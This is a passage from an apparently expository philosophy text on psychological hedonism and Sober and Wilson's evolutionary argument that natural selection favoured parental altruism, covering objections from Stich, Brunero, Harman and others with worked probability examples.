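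Dietz thinks that all three theories can avoid the problem with a small change. Hedonists can say that hiking itself is good for a woman who enjoys it, and that her pleasure is what *makes* it good for her. She can then want to hike for its own sake without being mistaken. If hiking stopped pleasing her, she would stop thinking it good for her and lose the desire. Her desire is therefore for hiking but lasts only while she enjoys it, much as Garson's reinforcement hedonism claims.

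### Taking up other interests

Sidgwick thought the paradox did hedonists little harm in practice. He called the pursuit of one's own pleasure "practically self-limiting", meaning that a sensible person who pursues it will put it out of mind some of the time. He saw no great difficulty in this, because people often get so caught up in the means to an end that they forget the end. He thought that even someone who cared only about his own pleasure could come to care about other things by working at them. For example, a man who finds his life dull may take up scientific work just to be occupied. At first it bores him, but after a while he wants to get the result, and then he enjoys the work. Sidgwick thought people were usually happiest when they alternated between being absorbed in something and attending to their own enjoyment.

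Mill's experience suggests that this can be harder than it sounds. During his depression he was convinced that caring about other people was the surest source of happiness, but knowing this didn't make him care. He felt that his education had left him with "a well-equipped ship and a rudder, but no sail". He read the whole of Byron in the hope of feeling something, and it made him worse. The first thing that helped was a passage he came across by chance in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, about a boy who resolves to take his dead father's place in the family. Wordsworth's poems, which he had picked up out of curiosity, helped later. Sidgwick agreed that people can't usually produce a desire by willing it, but he thought they could put themselves in situations where it would grow. Mill's case isn't strong evidence against Sidgwick's view, because it is the experience of one man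 during a depression.

When Sidgwick's method works, people may no longer want only pleasure for its own sake. Sidgwick followed the philosopher Francis Hutcheson in holding that we can cultivate kindness for the sake of its pleasures, but that the desire this produces is to do good to others for their sake. Whatever its origin, that is an ultimate desire for something other than pleasure. Psychological hedonism is compatible only with a milder kind of success, in which a player forgets about pleasure for an hour but still wants to win only as a means to it. This would deal with the problem of attention, but it wouldn't help Ruth, who needs to want something other than pleasure for its own sake.

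If people like Ruth could have no pleasure, psychological hedonism would be false, because people do enjoy things and so would have to want something besides pleasure. But Dietz's conclusion applies only to people who have been rational and well informed all their lives, and psychological hedonists can reply that nobody has been. If they also accept his premise about pleasure, they have to say that all human enjoyment depends on some mistake, ignorance or lapse of reason. They would do better to deny the premise and say that pleasure is just a feeling.

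The milder forms of the paradox don't threaten psychological hedonism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theory allows for people who aim at pleasure and fail to get it, like the person under the scalding shower.

### Pleasure and surviving children

Natural selection would not have weeded out hedonists just because they failed to get pleasure. Selection works only on behaviour, and a parent can be bad at getting pleasure but good at raising children. A hedonist who pulls his child out of a frozen lake may get little enjoyment from the rescue, perhaps because he keeps checking how relieved he is, but his child is still alive and no less likely to pass on his genes. The same could happen in every generation, so a family of hedonists could get little pleasure and still have many descendants.

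An evolutionary argument therefore needs a further premise that connects the parent's pleasure with the child's survival. The premise might be that parents who get little pleasure take worse care of their children, for instance because they become discouraged. This may be true of some parents, but others might still do what was needed. Mill kept doing his usual work throughout the winter of his depression, mechanically and from habit.

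Another possibility is that whatever reduces the parent's pleasure also makes the child less safe. A father focused on his own dread has less attention for the cracks in the ice. A mother who misjudges what will make her feel better may also do the wrong thing for the child. In these cases the distraction or the bad choice would reduce fitness, but the loss of pleasure by itself still would not.

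A more promising premise is that a parent can feel better without making the child any safer. Sidgwick noticed that the easiest way to escape the pain of sympathy is often to think about something other than the person who is suffering, and that people sometimes deal with the pain of an unsatisfied desire by suppressing the desire. A parent who did either at the lake would get the relief he wanted, but the child would drown. The paradox of hedonism doesn't cover this case, because his pursuit of relief succeeds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also restricts the paradox to the pursuit of pleasure and leaves open whether trying to avoid pain is self-defeating too. Selection depends on how often the actions that make a parent feel better also keep the child alive.

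## Why would natural selection favour a parent who wants the child to be safe?

In the last chapter of *Unto Others*, and again in their 2000 summary of the book, Sober and Wilson compare parents who know equally well when their children are in trouble but differ in what they ultimately want. They argue that parents who want the child safe for its own sake will help more dependably than parents who want only to feel better, and so will leave more descendants.

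Few people would dispute the argument's assumptions. Human parents help their children a great deal over many years, and their desires lead them to do so. Natural selection must have had something to do with this, since, as Stich points out, parents who fail to provide care run a serious risk of never having grandchildren. We hardly need evolutionary theory to know that most parents want their children to live and be healthy. Sober and Wilson hoped the theory would help show whether parents want this for its own sake or only as a means. They argued against hedonism because they thought it was the hardest version of egoism to refute.

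The first half of *Unto Others* defends group selection, the disputed idea that traits can spread because they help whole groups do better than others. But a reviewer in the London Review of Books noticed that the argument about parents doesn't use group selection. The argument requires only that some parents have more descendants than others because of what they want.

### How selection chooses between mechanisms

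A behaviour can't evolve by itself, because something inside the organism has to produce it. If parental care evolved, so did a proximate mechanism for it, which in humans includes motives. Sober and Wilson can therefore ask the same questions about a parent's motives that a biologist might ask about the workings of a much simpler organism.

Their simple organism is a bacterium that lives in water and has to avoid oxygen. It could have an oxygen detector and swim away whenever the detector responds. If there is more oxygen near the surface, it could instead have a depth detector and swim down whenever it gets too high. The oxygen detector is a direct solution because it responds to what matters for the bacterium's fitness, while the depth detector is an indirect solution because it responds to something correlated with oxygen. A bacterium could also have both detectors.

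Sober and Wilson use three criteria to judge which of these would evolve:

- **Availability.** Selection can only spread a variant that some ancestors already had. If no ancestral bacterium had any molecule that reacted to oxygen, the depth detector might spread however poor it was.
- **Reliability.** A detector is more reliable the more often it makes the bacterium swim away when there is oxygen to escape.
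- **Energetic efficiency.** Bacteria need energy to build and run a detector, and could have used that energy to reproduce. A slightly worse detector could win if it were much cheaper.

Indirect solutions do evolve. Some real bacteria contain chains of magnetic crystals that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so a bacterium that swims north along it reaches deeper water with less oxygen. Many of these bacteria also respond to oxygen itself, so they have something like both of the detectors in the example.

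### The Direct/Indirect Asymmetry Principle

Depth matters to the bacterium's fitness only because of oxygen. Two bacteria surrounded by equal amounts of oxygen will do equally well even if one is near the surface and the other is far below. But if two bacteria are at the same depth and one has less oxygen around it, that one will do better. Philosophers express this by saying that oxygen "screens off" depth from fitness. In terms of probability,

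*P*(survival | oxygen level and depth) = *P*(survival | oxygen level).

Once we know the oxygen level, we learn nothing more about the bacterium's chances from its depth. Kusser and Spohn used the term in the same sense for actions and the desires behind them.

Screening off is the basis of what Sober and Wilson call the Direct/Indirect Asymmetry Principle. The principle is that the direct detector is more reliable than the indirect one, provided that

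- oxygen screens off depth from fitness,
- oxygen and depth are less than perfectly correlated,
- the direct detector registers oxygen at least as accurately as the indirect detector registers depth, and
- other things are equal, including how well the bacterium acts on each signal.

A short calculation shows what each condition contributes. Suppose that both detectors are accurate with probability *a*, and that depth is a correct guide to oxygen with probability *r*. The oxygen detector steers the bacterium correctly with probability *a*. The depth detector steers it correctly if the reading is right and depth is a good guide, or if the reading is wrong and depth is a bad guide, because the two errors then cancel out. If the errors are unrelated, this has probability *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). Subtracting this from *a* gives the advantage of the direct detector:

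(1 − *r*)(2*a* − 1).

The oxygen detector's advantage is positive whenever the correlation is imperfect (*r* is below 1) and the detectors are better than chance (*a* is above ½). If *r* and *a* are both 0.9, the oxygen detector is right 90% of the time and the depth detector 82% of the time. If *r* is 1, the advantage disappears, because depth then predicts oxygen perfectly.

The result can change if the two detectors aren't equally accurate. Suppose depth is easier to detect than oxygen, so that the depth detector is 99% accurate and the oxygen detector is still 90% accurate. If depth correctly indicates oxygen 95% of the time, the bacterium with the depth detector will go the right way about 94% of the time and do better than its rival. The principle therefore doesn't imply that direct solutions are always better. Anyone who applies it to parents has to show that wanting the child safe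 moves a parent to act at least as dependably as distress does.

### The Two-is-Better-than-One Principle

Sober and Wilson's other principle, the Two-is-Better-than-One Principle, concerns a bacterium with both detectors. If each detector alone makes the right behaviour more likely, and the two work at least somewhat independently, then together they are more reliable than either alone. In the example where the oxygen detector misses oxygen 10% of the time and the depth detector fails to warn of it 18% of the time, both will fail only 1.8% of the time if their failures are independent. A bacterium that swims away when either detector responds will then escape 98.2% of the time.

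However, this bacterium will also swim away more often when there is no oxygen. The oxygen detector alone would give a false alarm 10% of the time, but with two detectors, at least one will give a false alarm about 26% of the time. Two detectors are better than one in this arrangement only if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. This is plausible for parents, because a needless run to the lake takes only a few minutes, while a child may die if the parent doesn't run when the ice has broken.

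Sober and Wilson point out that backup systems are common in living things, and that engineers put them into machines such as the space shuttle. Stich replies that backups also have drawbacks, and that natural selection has often left vital organs, such as the heart and liver, without one.

### Three rules for parental care

Sober and Wilson apply both principles to three kinds of parent, each of whom follows a different rule:

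- The **hedonist** helps the child when helping is the way to get the most pleasure and the least pain. Evolution has made this parent feel good when the child does well and bad when the child does badly.
- The **altruist** helps when helping will be good for the child.
- The **pluralist** has both motives, and either can lead to help.

In the hedonist, the child's danger leads to help through these steps:

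> danger → belief that the child is in danger → distress → action

In the altruist, there is one step fewer:

> danger → belief that the child is in danger → action

The altruist may be just as upset as the hedonist, but would help even without the distress, because believing that the child is in danger and wanting the child to be safe are enough. A hedonist who believed that the child was in danger but felt no distress, and expected none, would have no reason to help.

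Both parents have to find out about the danger before they can respond to it, so even the altruist doesn't respond directly to the child's welfare. Sober and Wilson therefore call altruism a "relatively direct" solution. They treat the parent's distress much as they treat depth in the case of the bacterium. The child's survival affects how many descendants the parent has, and the distress matters only through what it makes the parent do. This is probably close to the truth but not exactly true, since years of worry might also affect a parent's fitness by damaging their health.

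The principle also requires an imperfect correlation between the belief and the distress. Sober and Wilson think it "quite improbable" that the two would always go together. Most people have at some time been too tired or numb to feel what the situation called for. During his depression, Mill knew what he had reason to care about but felt very little. A hedonistic parent in that state might see the hole in the ice but not feel enough dread to run to help.

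But Mill's case also shows why the condition about accuracy matters, because his desires faded along with the feelings that went with them. If whatever dulls a parent's distress dulls the desire for the child's safety just as much, the altruist gains little from having one step fewer. Sober and Wilson's argument works best if people can go on wanting something while feeling little about it. Tired parents seem to do this when they get up at night for a crying baby, though they feel little besides the wish to sleep.

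Sober and Wilson's argument applies most clearly to a hedonistic parent who acts to end existing distress. They think it applies equally to one who acts to avoid future distress, but Stich disagrees, because that parent doesn't need to feel distressed before acting.

### An example with numbers

Some invented numbers show how much difference the extra step could make. Suppose that when a child is in danger, the parent learns of it 95% of the time. 90% of the time, this belief causes enough distress to act on. Each motive, once active, leads to the right action 98% of the time, and the steps fail independently.

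| Parent | Calculation | How often the child gets help |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 | 83.8% |
| Altruist | 0.95 × 0.98 | 93.1% |
| Pluralist | 0.95 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.118) | 94.8% |

The figures in the last row are calculated from the ways the pluralist can fail. Once this parent knows of the danger, the altruistic motive fails 2% of the time. The hedonistic motive succeeds 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2% of the time, so it fails 11.8% of the time. Both fail only about 0.2% of the time, so a pluralist who knows of the danger almost always helps.

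The altruist helps more often than the hedonist, by about nine percentage points, entirely because the hedonist's belief must first cause distress. If that step never failed, the two parents would be equally reliable. The hedonist could do better if distress led to action much more reliably than the altruistic motive did. For example, if the altruistic motive led to action only 85% of the time, the altruist would help in 80.8% of cases, compared with 83.8% for the hedonist.

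The pluralist helps the child only 1.7 percentage points more often than the altruist, because both of the pluralist's motives depend on the same belief. A parent who hasn't heard that the ice has broken has no cause for distress and no reason to run. No parent in the example can help more than 95% of the time, however many motives they have. If each motive depended on a separate source of information about the danger, the child would get help about 98.9% of the time.

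The altruist's main weakness is not knowing about the danger, so better hearing might help more than a second motive. An altruist who learned of the danger 97% of the time would help in 95.1% of cases, slightly more than the pluralist. A hedonist who gained an altruistic desire, however, would help in 94.8% of cases instead of 83.8%. So in this example, selection would strongly favour adding altruism to hedonism, but only weakly favour adding hedonism to altruism.

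The two motives can also conflict. Sober and Wilson say pluralism is more reliable unless the two pathways "hopelessly confound each other". The water in the lake is painfully cold, and a parent who wants to avoid pain has a reason to stay out. If that reason stopped the pluralist in 2% of the cases where they would otherwise have helped, the pluralist's figure would fall to 92.9%, a little below the altruist's.

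### When the pain comes first

The Direct/Indirect Asymmetry Principle doesn't always favour desires about the outside world. Sober and Wilson give the case of someone who burns a finger, where the principle favours hedonism. The person feels pain and learns from the pain that the finger is injured, so the steps come in a different order:

> injury → pain → belief that the finger is injured

Someone who wants to be free of pain has a reason to act as soon as something hurts. Someone whose only relevant desire was for an undamaged body would have no reason to act until they believed they were being damaged, so here the desire about the body has the extra step. Suppose a burn hurts 95% of the time, the pain leads to that belief 90% of the time, and each motive leads to action 98% of the time. Then wanting to end the pain protects the finger in 93.1% of cases, and wanting an undamaged body protects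 it in 83.8%. These are the same figures as for the parents, but here the hedonistic motive is the more reliable one.

A cook who touches a hot pan pulls her hand away by reflex, before any desire is involved. But her desires affect what she does next, such as keeping the finger off the pan and holding it under cold water. Pain seems hard to replace in guiding this behaviour. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves, even when they know that hot things burn.

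A burn hurts before the cook has formed any belief about it, but a parent feels dread after coming to believe that the child is in danger. No nerve runs from the child's body to the parent's brain, so the parent has to learn of the danger by seeing, hearing or being told. If Sober and Wilson are right, we should expect pluralism, in which people want to avoid pain for its own sake, because this protects their own bodies, and also want their children to be safe for its own sake.

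The burned finger also gives a better reason to expect pluralism than the 1.7 percentage points in the example. Parents would have an ultimate desire to avoid pain even if that desire did nothing for their children, because parents need it to look after themselves. We can therefore explain why they have it without the Two-is-Better-than-One Principle, and without supposing that selection added it to a race of pure altruists.

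Since natural selection tends to favour direct solutions, it might seem that it should favour a parent who wants descendants over one who wants a safe child. Why evolution didn't produce a desire for descendants is a separate question.

### Could altruism have evolved as easily as hedonism?

Natural selection could favour altruism for its reliability only if some ancestral parents had altruistic desires and altruism didn't use too much energy. Sober and Wilson argue that altruism was at least as available as hedonism. A hedonistic parent already needs to tell whether the child is doing well or badly, and already wants the child to do well, though only as a means to pleasure. An altruistic parent needs the same beliefs and a desire for the same thing, but that desire doesn't depend on a further desire for pleasure. Sesardic (1999), reviewing their book in *Altruism*, describes this as building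 an altruist by reorganising the psychological parts that the egoist already has.

The hedonist also needs some thoughts that the altruist doesn't. Parents who help a child in order to end their own distress have to believe that helping will end it. Stich adds that they have to know that they feel bad and why. A creature with no idea of its own feelings couldn't be this kind of hedonist, but it might still want its young to be safe.

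Reorganising existing parts to produce altruism may be harder than it sounds, but hedonism faces nearly the same difficulty. Wanting the child's safety for its own sake might require genes that build a desire about children into the brain. A hedonistic parent could already feel pain and could learn to want the child's safety as a means of avoiding it. But the child's danger has to cause the parent distress, so genes would have to build that connection into the brain instead. Neither task is obviously easier, which supports Sober and Wilson's modest claim that there is no reason to think altruism was less available.

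Sober and Wilson say much the same about energy. Seeing that a child is in danger and working out how to help probably use the most energy, and every kind of parent has to do both. Hedonism has few ultimate desires, but Sober and Wilson argue that this simplicity requires complexity elsewhere, in the feelings and instrumental desires that have to connect pleasure and pain to everything that matters for survival. Pluralists do have more machinery than pure hedonists, but if they need to avoid pain anyway, they add only one more ultimate desire.

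None of this shows that altruistic and hedonistic desires were equally easy to build and maintain. Sober and Wilson had no measurements of this, and nobody knows what ancestral brains had available. They argue that altruism is more reliable and has no known disadvantage that would offset this.

### How strong is the conclusion?

Sober and Wilson conclude that natural selection "is unlikely to have given us purely egoistic motives". They call their case provisional, but say that it provides evidence for psychological altruism. The two principles hold only if other things are equal, and the argument gives some reason to think that other things were equal.

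The reviewer in the London Review of Books called the argument "suggestive" but "incomplete", and wanted a precise model of the costs and benefits of each motive. Building such a model from the invented numbers would require further assumptions, such as that every child meets exactly one danger, dies if the parent doesn't help, and otherwise grows up to have the same motives as the parent. On those assumptions, altruists would raise 11% more surviving children than hedonists. If the population started with 1% altruists and 99% hedonists, altruists would make up 99% of it in fewer than ninety generations.

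The advantage is much smaller if such dangers are rare. If only one child in twenty ever met one, altruists would raise less than half a per cent more surviving children than hedonists. Selection can still spread a trait with so small an advantage over enough generations, but an equally small disadvantage could cancel it. The pluralist's advantage over the pure altruist is even smaller. It is 1.8% when every child meets a danger, and less than a tenth of a per cent when one in twenty does. Nobody has the real figures a model would need to settle the matter: how often ancestral children needed help, how often distress failed to arise, and what disadvantages each motive carried.

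Sesardic thought the argument was original but largely speculative, and said Sober and Wilson acknowledged this. It deals with beliefs and desires very abstractly, and scientists understood little about the physical processes behind them. He expected many judgements about reliability and availability would have to change as scientists learned more. He also found it odd that Sober and Wilson trusted this conjecture so much when they were so pessimistic about the psychologist Daniel Batson's experiments on altruism, which had at least produced some results.

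Sober and Wilson also argue that hedonists would be less reliable, because they might learn to stop helping if it brought them little relief, and because their distress would have to be strong enough to outweigh every competing pleasure. Stich thinks that these arguments and the one about the missing step all fail, because evolution could have made a hedonist just as dependable.

The reviewer in the London Review of Books also asked whether an altruistic motive would affect behaviour towards anyone besides the parent's own children. A parent who wants their own child to be safe might come to want the same for a neighbour's child, and spend time and food on that child too. Alternatively, love of children might be just one product of a broader mechanism that also governs how people treat friends and sexual partners. In either case, selection would act on all the mechanism's effects, and not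 just on how reliably it leads parents to rescue their children.

Sober and Wilson briefly suggest that pluralism might also have helped members of a group to take care of one another. The reviewer answered that group members might do better by helping only those who were likely to return the favour. This reply is much stronger for neighbours than for children. Egoists may lose nothing by helping neighbours only when they themselves benefit, but a parent who lets a child drown has fewer descendants, whether or not the child could ever have returned the favour.

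## Could a pleasure-seeking parent be just as reliable?

Stich thinks a hedonistic parent could be just as dependable as an altruistic one. To show this, he worked out what such a hedonist would have to believe and feel, in more detail than Sober and Wilson had.

### Two designs for a hedonistic parent

Stich begins with the altruistic parent, whose ultimate desire is to do whatever will help the child most. At the lake, this parent believes that fetching the ladder is the best way to help, and so wants to fetch it and does.

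Stich's hedonists reason in the same way, and they also want to do whatever will help the child most, but only as a means. Their ultimate desire is to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, so they need a further belief that connects helping with how they will feel. He describes two versions:

- **Avoiding future pain.** The parent believes that they will feel bad later if they don't do what is most helpful. They need not feel anything yet.
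- **Ending present pain.** The child's danger makes the parent feel bad. The parent notices the feeling, believes that the child's danger is causing it, and believes that when they feel bad for this reason, doing what is most helpful will stop it.

In the invented figures for the three kinds of parent, hedonists helped less often than altruists (83.8% of cases against 93.1%) only because their belief didn't always cause enough distress. A parent who wants to avoid future pain doesn't need to feel distress first, so they will also help in 93.1% of cases, as long as they keep the belief about future pain.

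### When distress fails, or isn't strong enough

Stich agrees with Sober and Wilson that a parent's belief will sometimes fail to cause distress, since almost any psychological mechanism fails now and then. He doubts that this would have stopped hedonism from evolving, because anger, disgust and fear work in much the same way. Imagine a creature that feels no fear but has an ultimate desire to protect itself whenever it believes it is in danger. By Sober and Wilson's reasoning, this creature should be more reliable than we are, because its beliefs don't have to produce a feeling before it acts. But people do feel fear, so Sober and Wilson would have to explain why parental care would have evolved to work without feelings when escaping from tigers did not.

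Fear is weaker evidence for hedonism itself. A man who runs from a tiger may want to get away from the tiger, not just to stop feeling afraid. If he wanted only to stop feeling afraid, a fast enough sedative would satisfy him just as well. Fear could make him run faster and keep his mind on the tiger even if what he wants is to stay alive. Dread could do the same for an altruistic parent. So the example shows that evolution often puts a feeling between a belief and an action, but it leaves open whether people act to change the feeling.

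Sober and Wilson also argue that the distress must be strong enough. A hedonist's pleasure at seeing the children do well has to exceed the pleasure of eating chocolate ice cream or having a massage, which they think "may require some tricky engineering". Stich again compares this to fear. Someone who meets a tiger on a path has to be much more afraid of the tiger than of stubbing a toe while running away, and evolution produced this difference.

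The philosopher Edouard Machery pointed out to Stich that an altruist's desires also have to be the right strength. A pluralist at the lake wants the child to be safe and also wants to stay out of freezing water, and the child will drown unless the first desire is stronger. Likewise, the hedonist's dread has to be worse than the cold. Sober and Wilson would need to show that it is harder for evolution to get the strength of feelings right than the strength of desires, and they give no reason to think so.

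### The cost of a second motive

Stich disputes Sober and Wilson's argument that two motives are safer than one. He points out that the space shuttle, their own example, had crucial systems without backups, as the loss of Columbia showed. Parental care, like the heart, might have no backup because one would take too many resources, and Sober and Wilson don't show otherwise.

Adding a second motive might take far fewer resources than adding a second heart, though. Another heart would need its own muscle and blood supply, while a hedonist who also came to want the child safe for its own sake could use beliefs they already had. A better defense of hedonism is that a second motive would add little. If a parent avoiding future pain already helps in 93.1% of cases, adding a fully independent altruistic motive would raise this only to 95.0%. The two motives wouldn't be fully independent either,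 because both rely on the parent's belief about how best to help, and a parent who wrongly believes a ladder is long enough will fail with either motive.

### A hedonist who learns that care doesn't pay

Sober and Wilson's remaining argument is that hedonists might learn not to help. Suppose a baby has colic and cries for weeks whatever its father does, so holding it brings him no relief. If relief is his only reason for holding the baby, he may learn from experience to stop.

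Stich objects that what the father learns depends on why he thinks the relief didn't come. He may decide that he was holding the baby the wrong way, and try another. He would then give up a belief about how to help, but still believe that helping would make him feel better.

Even so, Stich calls the argument powerful and original. Both of his hedonists depend on a belief about how helping will affect their feelings, which an altruist doesn't need, and a person can lose such a belief. Experience might count against it, or the parent might adopt a theory, sensible or not, that conflicts with it. A father might become convinced that guilt always fades within a week. Without the belief, the parent has no reason to look after the child. This is much worse than sometimes failing to feel distressed. If one hedonist in fifty lost the belief for good, hedonists as a group would still help in about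 91.2% of cases, but the children of those who lost it would get no help.

All four arguments depend on facts about parents that Sober and Wilson didn't have. Piccinini and Schulz (2018) describe their own evolutionary argument in *The Ways of Altruism* as inconclusive but "a fruitful starting point for more detailed investigations", and these four could be described the same way. The table lists what someone would have to find out before each argument could count as evidence against hedonism.

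| Argument | Does it work against a parent avoiding future pain? | What someone would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Distress may not arise | No | How often parents who know of a danger feel too little to act, and whether they go on wanting the child safe when this happens |
| Distress may be too weak | No, since this parent need not feel distress first | Whether feelings are harder to set at the right strength than desires |
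| Two motives are safer than one | Only slightly | What a second motive costs, and how often both fail together |
| Hedonists may unlearn care | Yes | Whether parents who get no relief from caring for a child care for it less |

### A belief that experience can't change

In reply to the argument about unlearning, Stich says the hedonist may not need an ordinary belief. People can give up an ordinary belief because of almost anything else they believe, but they also have belief-like states that are much harder to change. In 1978 Stich named these *sub-doxastic* states, from the Greek word for belief. People usually can't discover them by introspection.

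His best-known example is grammar. According to Noam Chomsky and his followers, speakers rely on grammatical rules that they can't state. Someone may believe a book that gets these rules wrong and still speak exactly as before. Stich also cites the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, who hold that young children have innate "core beliefs" about physical objects and number. Many people later learn theories that contradict these assumptions. If Carey and Spelke are right, the assumptions survive unchanged and still affect how people perform in experiments.

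Sub-doxastic states can take part in something like reasoning. In a hedonistic parent, such a state could combine with the desire for pleasure to produce a desire to help the child, as an ordinary belief would. Suppose the father of the baby with colic has a sub-doxastic state whose content is that helping his child will stop his pain. Neither weeks of crying nor a theory about guilt will change that state, so he will want to help his child for as long as he wants to avoid pain. He is no more likely than an altruist to lose the desire to help, so natural selection would not favour the altruist for being reliable.

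Sober and Wilson wrote that a hedonist's desire to help would last only if the parent was "trapped by an unalterable illusion". Stich accepts this description and thinks that evolution could well have produced such an illusion, because some false representations increase fitness. He concludes that Sober and Wilson have given no evidence for altruism because they haven't ruled out this possibility, though he doesn't claim that parents really are like this.

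However, it matters what the fixed state represents. A parent may be unable to doubt that helping will stop the pain, and still learn that walking away from the lake, or having a few drinks, will stop it too. If these are easier, a hedonist will choose them, and the child will drown. So the parent would need a fixed state representing that *only* helping will work, or that nothing else will work as well. The parent avoiding future pain does better, because this parent expects to feel bad after not helping, whatever else they do. But they must also expect to feel *very* bad, or they will stay out of the cold water. Schulz (2013), in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, describes a "sticky" belief that helping others is the best way to get the most pleasure, which would meet both requirements. It is much less clear that evolution could build this belief into a parent who can often see that it isn't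 true.

### Would this still be hedonism?

A parent with the fixed state would be hard to recognise as a hedonist. Suppose we offered the parent at the lake a pill that prevents any bad feelings about the child, now or later. A hedonist with ordinary beliefs who trusted the pill would take it and not attempt a rescue. But the hedonist with the fixed state would still run for the ladder, because nothing they learned about the pill could change that state. They would probably tell us, sincerely, that they hadn't been thinking about their own feelings.

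On Sober and Wilson's definition, wanting something only as a means requires a *belief*. If a sub-doxastic state isn't a belief, this parent's desire for the child's safety doesn't meet the definition and so counts as ultimate. Stich thinks it more natural to call the desire instrumental, since the parent has it only because they think, in some sense, that satisfying it will satisfy their desire to avoid pain.

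Stich's later work makes this answer harder to accept. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich (2016) imagines a teenager, Tom, who wants to go for a long run every day because he wants to make the US Olympic track team. Tom later realises that he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run every day, though he doesn't think running will get him anything else he wants. Stich says that the desire has become ultimate. In a note, he adds that both sides of the debate would say the same about a person who wants someone else to be well and doesn't *now* believe that this will satisfy any other desire. The father of the baby with colic may no longer believe that helping will bring him relief. If so, and if only beliefs count, his desire to help is ultimate and he is an altruist.

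Stich could answer that the two cases differ in what keeps the desire going. Tom would still want to run if he lost all interest in the Olympics. The father's desire to help still depends, through the fixed state, on his desire to avoid pain, and would disappear if he stopped minding pain. This difference is probably the best reason to call the father a hedonist.

Brunero contrasts Barry, who gets a warm feeling from wanting his father to be healthy, with Alice, who wants her father to be healthy because she believes that this will make her mother happy. The father with the fixed state falls somewhere between the two. He has a state that Barry lacks, which represents helping as a way to feel better and plays a part in his reasoning, but he can't find it, question it or give it up, as Alice can with her belief. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether he is a hedonist, but he isn't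 the calculating parent people usually have in mind when they argue about hedonism.

### A hedonist who behaves just like an altruist

In 2002, before Stich, Brunero suggested that a hedonist could behave exactly as an altruist would. He described a mechanism called EGO-ALT. Like an altruistic desire, it leads parents to help whenever they think this would be best for their children, but they help only because doing so spares them guilt or gives them a warm feeling. He argued that the two mechanisms were equally likely to evolve because they produce the same behaviour.

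The philosopher Gilbert Harman had raised a more general difficulty in 2000. Sober and Wilson claim that psychological evidence can't refute hedonism, because hedonists can always find another explanation, and that evolutionary theory makes hedonism unlikely. Harman said that to establish the first claim properly, they would need a general method for turning any account of people's motives into a hedonistic one. But such a method would also turn Sober and Wilson's altruistic parent into a hedonist who does all the same things, and natural selection couldn't favour one parent over the other, which would undermine the second claim.

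Sober and Wilson might reply that their hedonist does behave differently, because it helps less often. Brunero anticipated this reply. He argued that if altruists and hedonists differ in how reliably they look after their children, psychologists could presumably observe the difference, and there would be no need to turn to evolution. Rosas (2002) reached a similar conclusion in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*, arguing that the reliability argument and the experiments depend on the same everyday assumptions about how desires lead to action, so Sober and Wilson were wrong to accept one and reject the other.

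Selection can act on differences too small for psychologists to measure, which offers a partial way out of the dilemma. Suppose that altruists help in 95% of emergencies and hedonists in 94%. To detect this difference reliably, an experimenter would need about 8,000 parents of each kind, and would already have to know which were which. But if every child met one such emergency and died without help, altruists could go from 1% of the population to 99% in fewer than 900 generations. So we could, in principle, learn something from evolutionary theory that we can't learn from experiments. This doesn't work for a hedonist who behaves exactly like the altruist, such as the one with the fixed state, because selection can't favour either of them over the other.

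Even then, the two parents might differ in how easily they could have evolved or in how much energy they use. Sober and Wilson dealt with these questions only briefly, mostly by arguing that altruism was at no disadvantage. The philosopher John Lemos challenged them on both and concluded that their argument in its current form wasn't strong enough to refute hedonism. He didn't accept hedonism himself, but he found a better argument against it in Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that can supply any experience a person wants.

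Piccinini and Schulz argue that hedonism and altruism both came late. Bacteria and many insects respond to their surroundings automatically, without desires, and even the cells of a body often benefit other cells at their own expense. Evolution could produce this kind of helping more easily than any that needs desires, and probably did so earlier. So the original form of helping was neither egoistic nor altruistic, and there is no special reason to think that evolution started with hedonism and added altruism to it.

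### Feeling as a common currency

Hedonists also have a positive argument from biology. An animal often has to choose between things that have little in common. A hungry deer may see good grass in a place where a wolf could catch the deer, or it may be thirsty and cold when water and shelter are in opposite directions. To choose well, an animal seems to require a single scale for comparing such different needs. The physiologist Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, proposed that this scale is pleasure. On his theory, an animal settles all its competing needs by doing whatever brings the most pleasure.

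Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004) describes how Cabanac tested the idea on people. He first asked them to rate how much they enjoyed a video game. He then cooled the room they were in and asked them to rate how unpleasant the cold was. Finally, they played the game while he cooled the room. According to Cabanac, they always stopped as soon as the unpleasantness of the cold outweighed the pleasure of the game. He concluded that pleasure is what allows us to make "any, and I mean any" decision.

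A common scale would be useful. An animal that ranked ten needs by comparing every pair would have to make 45 comparisons, but if it rated the strength of each need on one scale, it would have only ten ratings to update. Ramírez and Cabanac (2003), in *Pleasure, the common currency of emotions*, extend the theory to feelings such as fear. They say that every emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, and that this is why emotions motivate us. The philosopher Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, thinks that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decisions, and that the usual account of beliefs and desires overlooks this.

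But the scale could be something other than pleasure. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, notes that researchers have proposed several others, including biological fitness, reward and various kinds of utility, and that some of these are incompatible. A pluralist could compare needs by the strength of the desires themselves. This would take ten numbers for ten needs, as Cabanac's theory does.

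How Cabanac measures pleasure also limits his evidence. In animals, he measures it by what they choose, so the claim that they choose whatever gives them the most pleasure is true by definition and can't explain their choices. The video game experiment is better, because people rated their feelings separately from their choices. But enjoying a game and feeling cold are both experiences of one's own. Sober and Wilson already accept that people want to avoid pain for its own sake when their own bodies are at risk, so they would expect this result. The experiment doesn't show what a parent would do for a child in cold water.

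Even if feelings do set the strength of every motive, we may still want things other than feelings. Prices let a shopper compare a winter coat with a month's groceries, but the shopper wants the coat or the groceries. Similarly, dread might make the child's danger count for more than the cold of the lake, but the parent could still want the child's safety. Hedonism requires the stronger claim that the parent is trying to change the feeling.

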